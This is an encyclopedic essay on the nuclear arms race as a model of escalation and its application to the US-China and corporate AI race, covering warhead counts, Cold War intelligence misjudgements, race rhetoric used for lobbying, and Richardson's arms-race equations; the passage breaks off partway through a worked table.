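# The nuclear arms race as a model of weapons escalation, and its application to AI

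## From one bomb to tens of thousands of warheads, and how AI came to be compared with them

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up or improve weapons largely in response to one another. In the nuclear arms race, which ran from the late 1940s to the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to build more and better nuclear weapons than the other. The United States tested the first nuclear bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. Four decades later the world held about 70,000 warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Strategists and game theorists have long treated the nuclear race as the standard case of two rivals escalating a technology that both had reason to fear. Since the 2010s, and much more often since 2023, scholars, officials and company heads have applied this model to advanced artificial intelligence, where the United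 States and China, along with a handful of firms, compete for the lead.

Nearly every comparison of AI with nuclear weapons uses two ideas from Cold War strategy, the security dilemma and deterrence. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to be safe make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Both can end up more heavily armed and more afraid even if neither wants a war. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, though definitions of both vary by author. Many writers prefer to call the contest over AI a technology race, meaning a competition to reach or lead in a technology that may have many uses besides weapons. Some of the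 disagreement over the nuclear comparison starts from that choice of term.

### The weapons and the count

The first nuclear weapons were fission bombs, which release energy by splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can reach far higher yields. Vaynman and Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, put the difference at roughly a thousandfold. They say both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs by 1953, but the Soviet device of that year was a smaller hybrid design, and a full two-stage Soviet bomb followed only in 1955. A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for a few minutes and then coasts, and its warhead can hit a target an ocean away about half an hour after launch. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) are warheads that allow one missile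 to strike several separate targets.

In 1945 the United States could deliver a nuclear weapon only by B-29 bomber, with each plane carrying one bomb. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, counts more than 40 types of aircraft that have carried American nuclear weapons since then. The armed services also adopted nuclear depth charges, torpedoes, artillery shells, land mines and the Davy Crockett, a small warhead that soldiers could fire from a jeep or a tripod. For longer distances the United States bought 3,234 intercontinental missiles and 2,783 missiles for submarines. Norris estimates that it built about 66,500 warheads of some 100 types. That is more than twice as many warheads as it ever held at one time, because new designs kept replacing old ones.

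At five-year steps the two stockpiles ran as follows.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 30,062 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 39,197 |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 37,000 |

The American figures from 1965 onward are official counts from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). In 1993, the government released the counts for 1946 to 1961. The Soviet figures are outside estimates, because Moscow has disclosed very little about the size of its stockpile.

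The United States built up its arsenal first. Its stockpile grew almost eightfold between 1955 and 1960, and the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the peak rate at about 5,000 weapons a year. In 1960 the United States had more than eleven warheads for every Soviet one. The National Academies estimate that the Soviet Union ran 6 to 10 years behind during the build-up. This is roughly consistent with the table, where the Soviet Union has fewer warheads in 1960 (1,605) than the United States had in 1955. The American count peaked at 31,255 in 1967 and then declined gradually, apart from a rise in the early 1970s. The Soviet count kept climbing for almost two more decades and passed the American count in the second half of the 1970s. Norris points to rivalry among the American armed services, a belief in technical superiority and an elastic notion of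 deterrence to explain why either state wanted so many weapons.

The warhead count is only a rough measure of force. A warhead for a battlefield gun and one for an intercontinental missile each count as one, though their yields may differ by a factor of thousands. The fall in the American total during the 1970s was not disarmament, because the United States was then fitting multiple warheads to its long-range missiles.

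Estimates of the world peak differ by thousands, partly because analysts count different things. The military stockpile consists of warheads in the custody of the armed forces and earmarked for their use. The total inventory adds retired warheads that are intact and awaiting dismantlement. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimated that in 2013 the world's stockpiles held a little over 10,000 warheads and its inventories more than 17,000. A popular dataset, Our World in Data's *Estimated nuclear warhead stockpiles, 1945 to 2023* (2024), includes retired warheads in the global total but not in each country's figure, so the country figures do not add up to the global total.

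Soviet secrecy explains another part of the spread. In 1993 the Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, relayed a New York Times report that the arsenal had peaked in 1986 at 45,000 warheads, 12,000 more than most people had believed. The new figure raised the two superpowers' combined total for that year from some 56,000 warheads to some 68,000. The revision seems to have affected CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a yearly table that an Indian disarmament coalition reposted. It lists 39,197 Soviet warheads in 1985 and 45,000 in 1986, which lifts the world total from 64,519 to 70,481. The Soviet estimates had risen by fewer than 2,000 a year over the previous five years, so the jump of almost 6,000 probably comes from joining two estimates rather than from a burst of production. The figure most used today is a world peak of approximately 70,300 in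 1986, from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*.

The total has since fallen by more than four fifths, mostly in the 1990s. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, put the world inventory at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles. The United States and Russia held almost 86 percent of the total inventory. The inventory still shrinks each year, but only because those two countries are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025.

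### How the comparison reached AI

Academics compared AI with nuclear weapons before politicians did. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tabulated how long other states took to match the first state to acquire the fission bomb, the hydrogen bomb and other strategic technologies. He wanted to assess whether the first developer of a superintelligence might gain a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice*, which he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in 2013, presented a formal model of rival AI teams tempted to skimp on safety.

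The phrase "AI arms race" reached a wider public in 2015 through an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Its signatories, many of them AI researchers, called such weapons the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no raw materials that are costly or hard to obtain, the signatories expected them to spread more widely.

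Two events in 2017 gave the phrase a geopolitical meaning. In July the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in September Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Also that year, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* examined nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology as precedents for how a government might manage a technology that transforms warfare.

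Objections soon followed. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warned that talk of a race could itself do harm, whether or not a race was under way, by persuading governments that they had no time for caution. Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), argued that military spending on AI was too small to fit the usual definition of an arms race, but that competition might still push militaries to field unsafe systems. Others set aside the question of whether AI resembled nuclear weapons and looked to nuclear history for lessons. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) studied the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to place atomic energy under an international authority, to learn what might happen if states tried to control AI in the same way.

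After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the comparison spread from journals to heads of government. In May 2023 several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That month Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects states' civilian nuclear material to check that it is not diverted to weapons. The agency they proposed would inspect and audit any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, backed the idea of such an agency in June.

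These proposals drew on the history of nuclear control. Within eighteen months, others were using the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, as a model for developing AI rather than controlling it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the American government would end up running a similar national project to build AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published an annual report whose first recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to and acquiring AGI. It proposed multi-year contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with the highest defence priority rating for the goods they need. The Commission described AGI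 as AI that would match humans in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

The recommendation was not binding, but officials continued to compare AI work with the Manhattan Project. Early in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, where the wartime programme had enriched uranium, and said that the country was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2" and had to win this race as it had won the earlier one. In November President Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science through the national laboratories, likened its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Some people who were equally worried about China disagreed with this approach. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025)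 that a crash programme would provoke rivals to sabotage it, and proposed a scheme modelled on nuclear deterrence instead.

By 2026 the comparison was common in newspaper commentary. The historian Niall Ferguson's *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among about five American companies and the other between the United States and China. Ferguson wants a strategic doctrine for AI, like the one Henry Kissinger's 1957 book on nuclear weapons helped to supply for the bomb. The columnist Andreas Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* tries several Cold War images, beginning with J. Robert Oppenheimer's two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Kluth finds this image too hopeful for AI, because rivals who meet repeatedly can settle into stable deterrence and nothing about AI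 is stable yet. He prefers the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two adversaries holding matches in a room full of gasoline, where either may set off a disaster that neither intends.

*An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) often appears alongside comparisons of the AI and nuclear races, but it is about AI's effect on nuclear weapons. Submarines and mobile missiles survive by moving and hiding, and Paul Bracken, a Yale scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that AI, combined with new sensors, drones and hacked phones, makes them much easier to find. Whether AI has this effect is a separate question from whether the two races are alike. According to Kristensen and Korda, AI has so far entered nuclear command systems mainly in supporting roles such as maintenance and training.

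### Three claims in one comparison

People who liken AI to the bomb may be asserting any of three things, and they frequently assert more than one without saying so.

One claim is that the United States and China, or the leading AI companies, behave as the nuclear rivals did. On this view, they build in response to one another, misjudge each other's progress, and refuse to slow down for fear that the other side will not. This can be checked against archives for the nuclear arms race and, for AI, against budgets, chip purchases, release dates and leaders' stated reasons. The claim does not require AI to be capable of destroying a city. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, although no battleship could have ended civilisation.

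A separate claim concerns the size of the danger. It could be true even without a race, since a company with no competitors might still lose control of a system it had built. The 2023 statement on extinction makes this claim and does not mention how rivals behave. Evidence of the danger is harder to get than it was for the bomb. Physicists could calculate a weapon's blast from its yield, and after August 1945 anyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Estimates of the harm that advanced AI could do rest on tests and incidents involving present systems, and on forecasts about more capable ones. Experts disagree widely about those forecasts.

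Another claim is that the remedies used for nuclear weapons would also work for AI, whether these are deterrence, treaties that cap numbers or an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. This depends less on the rivals' motives than on physical facts about the technology. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium, and satellites can count missile silos. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, although the data centres that train the largest models are hard to hide. Someone could take a bleaker view than those who reject the comparison outright, by accepting that AI rivals act just as the nuclear powers did and that as much is at stake, but denying that anything that steadied the nuclear powers is available for AI.

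The public uses of the comparison combine these claims in different ways. Ferguson holds that AI has set off a race between powers, that this race is more dangerous than its predecessor, and that it needs Cold War doctrine and arms control. The OpenAI leaders' 2023 proposal relied on the claims about the size of the danger and the remedy. The Commission's recommendation assumed the rivalry and added that AGI, like the first bomb, is something a country must reach before its enemies do. Kluth accepts the comparison for most of his column but thinks it fails in one respect. The scorpions and the men with matches stand for people making choices about a technology, whereas AI systems may come to make choices themselves, and they need not share the human wish to avoid catastrophe. If he is right, the comparison is a weaker guide to how the players will behave, as well as to remedies, because there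 are no longer only two of them.

The parties also draw on different periods of nuclear history. Officials who call for a new Manhattan Project have 1942 to 1945 in mind, when the United States, fearing a German bomb, raced to be first and ended up as the only state with nuclear weapons, of which it had a handful. Those who call for arms control are usually thinking of the four decades that followed, when states that already had the bomb built tens of thousands of warheads.

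## How rivals misjudged each other's progress, and who gained from the alarm

Neither side in the nuclear race could see most of what the other was building. The Soviet Union kept foreigners away from its weapons plants and missile bases, and during the Second World War the Allies had known even less about German laboratories. A government in this position has to guess, and its planners lean towards the worst case the evidence allows, because overestimating a rival wastes money but underestimating one may lose a war. Intelligence analysts reinforced this habit, because they could sometimes work out how many weapons a rival's factories could produce but rarely how many its leaders had ordered. Officials then read estimates of what a rival could build as forecasts of what it would build.

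Overestimates do more than waste money, because a rival has to plan against the weapons a state buys even when the threat they were meant to meet is imaginary. The political scientist Charles Glaser uses the term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that fits poorly with the dangers a state faces. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, uses the idea to help explain two American programmes, the wartime atomic bomb and the first long-range missiles. Both drew their urgency from a mistaken belief that an enemy was ahead or soon would be.

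An air force that wants bombers, a firm that makes them and a candidate running against the government all benefit if the enemy looks strong. So does an enemy that is weaker than it wants to appear. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. Such groups can do this without lying, by repeatedly citing the high end of an uncertain range.

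### The German bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Several of the physicists who built the American bomb were refugees from Europe, and they knew how good their former colleagues were. Many people believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico.

In June 1942 Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, and the physicists advising him judged that an atomic bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Hitler decided against a crash programme, and German research continued on a modest scale. The United States was then starting to expand its own research into an industrial programme, and its leaders did not know that Germany was no longer competing.

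General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a scientific intelligence mission called Alsos to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got towards a bomb. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit was its scientific head. When Allied troops took Strasbourg in November 1944, the German scientists captured there would not talk, but HistoryNet recounts that Goudsmit found a large collection of their papers, including correspondence with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes his conclusion that month that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. After the war, Time reported, he told a Senate hearing that leading German physicists had thought the bomb was "a hundred years away" and that the Allies were even further from building one.

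The German physicists made the opposite mistake and underestimated their rivals. They had found the problem too hard and assumed that everyone else had too. In August 1945 the British were holding ten of them in an English country house with hidden microphones. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) reproduces part of the transcript from the evening when they heard about Hiroshima, in which Heisenberg suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed his own government.

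Goudsmit's discovery did not slow the American project. In 1944 the project cost about 0.4 percent of the country's gross domestic product, and its leaders had already considered using the bomb against Japan. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the weapon against Japan.

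Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb. In March 1944, by his own later account, he heard Groves say over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb, and he left on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. In a 1985 essay he recalled that most of those who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few worried about their careers.

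The Bulletin article grants that the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Misjudgement of Germany's progress explains why the project began, but not why its leaders carried on for the last nine months, when they had an accurate estimate. In any later race, better intelligence can likewise prevent a programme from starting for a bad reason, but a large programme soon acquires other reasons to continue.

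### The Soviet test of 1949

American officials then underestimated the Soviet Union. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the senior scientists advising the government on the bomb, warned that another country could catch up in three or four years. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as many as twenty, mainly because he believed it had very little good uranium ore. In an estimate dated 20 September 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union had already tested one in Kazakhstan on 29 August, built with help from its spies in the Manhattan Project.

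The Air Force had already detected the test. Its weather planes regularly patrolled the edge of Soviet territory, carrying filter paper that collected dust from the air. On 3 September a converted B-29 flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a paper that gave 85 radioactive counts a minute, above the 50 that triggered an alert. More than a hundred earlier alerts had come from natural causes such as volcanoes. This time other aircraft followed the air mass and collected more samples. Chemists measured the proportions of short-lived and longer-lived fission products in the dust and, because these decay at known rates, could calculate the date of the explosion. A panel chaired by Bush accepted the result on 19 September, the day before the CIA issued its estimate, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

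The patrols could show that a bomb had gone off, but not how many more the Soviet Union was making or how it would deliver them. The United States still had to infer those things, and after the surprise of 1949, most analysts probably didn't want to underestimate the Soviets again.

### The bomber and missile gaps

In July 1955 Western observers at an air show near Moscow counted 28 Bisons, new Soviet jet bombers. According to a widely repeated account, ten planes flew past, circled out of sight and came back with eight more. American analysts took the display as a sign of mass production, and within a year some were forecasting 800 Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960. The Soviet Union built fewer than 200. In 1956 Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, held hearings on the supposed bomber gap, and Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower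 had requested.

That July the CIA began flying the U-2, a spy plane that photographed Soviet territory from altitudes Soviet fighters could not reach. The Air Force believed that nearly a hundred Bison bombers were already in service. According to the CIA's declassified history of the U-2, photographs of nine bomber bases in the western Soviet Union showed none. Eisenhower could not use the pictures to answer his critics without admitting to the flights.

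The missile gap followed the same course on a larger scale. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A year later the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviet Union could field 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. As late as June 1961 they estimated that it had 50 to 100 launchers, though the Air Force put the number at about 120 and the Army and Navy at only a few.

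By September 1961, satellite photographs had led US intelligence agencies to cut their estimate of the Soviet ICBM force to between 10 and 25 launchers, a declassified report shows. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear planner at the RAND Corporation, later remembered the figure as four missiles at one site, Plesetsk, and the Bulletin article repeats his version. Four is close to what historians now think the Soviet Union had, but the agencies' estimate was less precise. On either count, the United States was ahead, with about forty ICBMs.

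Several parties gained from the mistaken belief in a missile gap. The Air Force bought missiles, and John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, was treated as if he had hundreds of them. In early 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary told reporters that there was no gap, but the administration still enlarged the missile programme.

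Interested parties were sometimes right. The Army and Navy had come closest to the truth about Soviet missiles, although they were competing with the Air Force for money and stood to gain from a low estimate. American estimates were also sometimes too low. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that for much of the 1960s American officials had forecast fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviet Union went on to deploy. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Outsiders had also underestimated the Soviet warhead stockpile.

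### Is China racing to superintelligence?

People who warn of an AI race with China usually claim both that Chinese laboratories are close behind the American ones and that the Chinese state is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence before the United States. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, disputes the claim that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which he circulated in 2025 and published as a book chapter in 2026. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story of a race for global dominance come almost exclusively from the West. He thinks the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. In a 2025 article in The Wire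 China, he and Kristy Loke found no sign of a large Chinese state investment in a Manhattan-type project. They reported that most of the government's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that the country's top leaders had not made it a national target.

Chinese plans fit this reading. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes. It mainly aims to spread AI through industry to raise growth and offset an ageing workforce. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 contains one cautious phrase about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Some of the country's best-known scientists, including Zhu Songchun and the Turing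 Award winner Andrew Yao, think AGI will require machines that act in the physical world, so they see less point in committing everything to ever larger language models.

Zhipu, one of the Chinese developers that openly aim at AGI, had raised only around $2 billion by the time of the Transformer article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A state project to build AGI would need to pool the country's computing power, and the Chinese government had made no concerted effort to do so.

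Published plans are limited evidence, since no public document mentioned the Manhattan Project either. There are also signs that China may be racing. Early in 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in support for the AI industry. Soon afterwards Reuters reported that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal and said the company would spend more than the 380 billion yuan it had already pledged over three years. That is a serious programme, but it belongs to a company rather than the state, and American firms were spending several times as much. In the autumn of 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear race, and judged that China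 did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

For those who take the Chinese challenge seriously, the key event was DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, and R1 is a model trained to reason through problems in steps. It performed close to o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier, and anyone could download it. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Many Americans had assumed that restrictions on chip exports, in force since October 2022, would keep Chinese laboratories much further behind. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. By July 2025, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), most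 technical experts put the American lead at no more than a couple of years and possibly only months.

Before R1 appeared, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that China was still very much in contention. He thought China could make fairly advanced chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked. He also expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI. If he is right, the party's present lack of interest is little reason for reassurance, because a government can change its priorities faster than a rival can rebuild a lead.

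DeepSeek's success resembles the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 more than the missile gap, because American observers underestimated what a rival's engineers could do with limited means. But a private firm built the R1 model, and its release revealed almost nothing about what China's leaders wanted. Anyone who cites it as proof that Beijing is racing to superintelligence repeats the mistake of the 1950s analysts, who inferred a government's intentions from its country's abilities.

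### The race claim as a lobbying tool

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors completed *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. They describe how the industry has used fear of China to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. The Transformer article, by one of the co-authors, draws on the study and includes many of its examples.

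In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI and Palantir, a data company that gave similar warnings, won large Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

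People have used the claim to support contradictory policies. Anthropic cites Chinese competition as a reason to tighten controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Biden officials restricted exports to stop China from reaching AGI first. Some of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near, and define victory as having the world run on American hardware and software. As in the 1950s, parties tend to see the threat in a way that suits what they sell. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government support.

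Self-interest does not explain everyone's alarm, however. Axios reporters who spoke privately with senior Biden officials found that concern about China dominated every conversation, which suggests the officials believed what they said. Researchers worried about catastrophic risk, who had no chips to sell or contracts to win, also helped shape the export controls. Transformer names the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, among the influences on that policy, and discloses that the foundation is its main funder.

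The most common domestic use of the race claim is to oppose regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a message to Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The resulting AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, yet the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* counts only three substantive references to China in the plan.

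Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this argument the Regulation Sacrifice. Its supporters believe that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but says the sacrifice makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, the rules it removes were really slowing companies down, and the country ends up safer on balance. He denies all three. He argues that leads disappear within months because AI spreads so easily, and that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. He also argues that each country that drops its safeguards makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable systems more likely for everyone, a situation he calls mutually assured deregulation.

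His case is uneven. The research he cites on environmental regulation mostly finds small effects on competitiveness, which supports the view that rules do little harm better than the view that they help. The narrowing lead can support either side. A lead that lasts only months does not seem worth giving up safety for. But a government that is only months ahead may see delay as especially dangerous, particularly if it believes that whoever first reaches superintelligence will keep the advantage for good.

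After R1 appeared, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that Biden had hamstrung American companies with his executive order on AI without asking whether China would do the same. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, make a different argument, that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out this argument and then disputes it. Even if the argument is a reason to be first, it doesn't follow that safety rules must go, and Anthropic itself supports some regulation along with strict export controls. The case for deregulation also assumes that the rules would cause enough delay to lose the lead, and the companies making the argument are the main source of information on how long that delay would be.

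In May 2026 an appeal to the race with China delayed a mild, voluntary measure in Washington and perhaps weakened it, even though Trump believed the United States was winning. He was due to sign an order creating a voluntary process for government review of the most advanced models before their release, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", as Lawfare reported. Sacks, who had by then left his post, had telephoned him that morning. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) gives Zuckerberg a key role in the lobbying as well. The industry was not united, and *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) found technology companies broadly in favour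 of testing. Less than two weeks later Trump issued an order that lets the government vet models for up to a month before release, according to Fortune (2026), whereas the earlier plan had involved sharing models up to 90 days ahead.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

The missile gap ended because a Soviet ICBM of 1961 needed a large launch site that a satellite could photograph. Analysts could count the sites and knew roughly what each missile could do. AI has no comparable unit to count. Rendall and colleagues say the technology "escapes easy counting" and add that the tests used to measure it are imprecise and often wrong. A model's score also depends on the tools and computing time the tester allows it. A company may keep its best systems unreleased for months, so outsiders see only what it has chosen to show.

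Bluffing is also easier with AI than it was with bombers, since Khrushchev had to fly real ones past his guests. The engineer Missy Cummings, whose work the Bulletin article discusses, warns that a state could fake progress in AI fairly cheaply and lead others to spend heavily pursuing abilities that nobody has. Models are also so easy to copy that a single theft can make any count out of date overnight.

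In AI, the closest equivalent to counting missiles is counting chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the analyst Chris McGuire argues that the factor to watch is a country's total computing power, which depends on how many chips it can make and how good they are. A speaker in a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand offered some support for this, quoting DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that bans on advanced chips, never money, were his firm's problem. But with R1, DeepSeek got more out of its chips than most outsiders had thought possible, so an analyst who had counted those chips correctly would still have underestimated the model.

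AI is in one respect easier to observe than missiles were, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish many of their best models. American researchers can download and test these models on the day of release, whereas the Soviet Union never handed over missiles for the United States to inspect. The published models give outsiders a minimum estimate of what Chinese laboratories can do, but not a maximum, and outsiders still can't tell from them what the government intends.

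Because intentions are so hard to observe, each side has to rely heavily on what the other says about itself. The American action plan, released in July 2025 during an AI conference in Shanghai, opened by stating that the United States was in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on China who attended the conference, heard a Chinese participant say that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues fear that if Americans keep insisting that China is racing, China may feel compelled to start, even if it is not racing now.

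## How one side's weapons drive the other's

People who fear that American talk of a race could push China into one assume that rivals arm because they see each other arming. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, put that assumption into a pair of equations. He began the work while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War and published it in 1919. It became widely known only in 1960, seven years after his death, through his book *Arms and Insecurity*.

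### Richardson's equations

Let x be the level of arms in country A and y the level in country B. Richardson supposed that each level changes over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each line is the speed at which a country's arms grow or shrink. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons. The coefficients a and b measure what Richardson called fatigue, the drag from the expense of maintaining the arms a country already has. The constants g and h are grievances, the pressure to arm that would remain even if the rival had no weapons. A grievance is negative when a country is content.

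The two countries are in balance when neither level is changing. Setting both lines to zero and solving them gives

x₀ = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y₀ = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl).

A balance matters only if the countries return to it after a disturbance. Let X and Y be their distances from it. The grievances then cancel, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Eliminating Y produces a single equation,

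d²X/dt² + (a + b) dX/dt + (ab − kl)X = 0,

whose solutions grow or shrink at the rates

λ = ½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)].

With the minus sign, λ is always negative. With the plus sign, it is negative only if the square root is smaller than a + b, and squaring both sides reduces this to ab > kl. So the race settles down if the product of the two fatigue coefficients is larger than the product of the two reaction coefficients. If it is smaller, disturbances grow over time.

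Suppose two identical countries start with no arms, with a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 10. If k = l = 0.4, kl is 0.16, which is less than ab (0.25), and each country's arms level off at 100. If k = l = 0.6, kl rises to 0.36, which is more than ab, and both arsenals grow without limit.

| Years | Arms on each side, k = l = 0.4 | Arms on each side, k = l = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 63 | 172 |
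| 20 | 86 | 639 |
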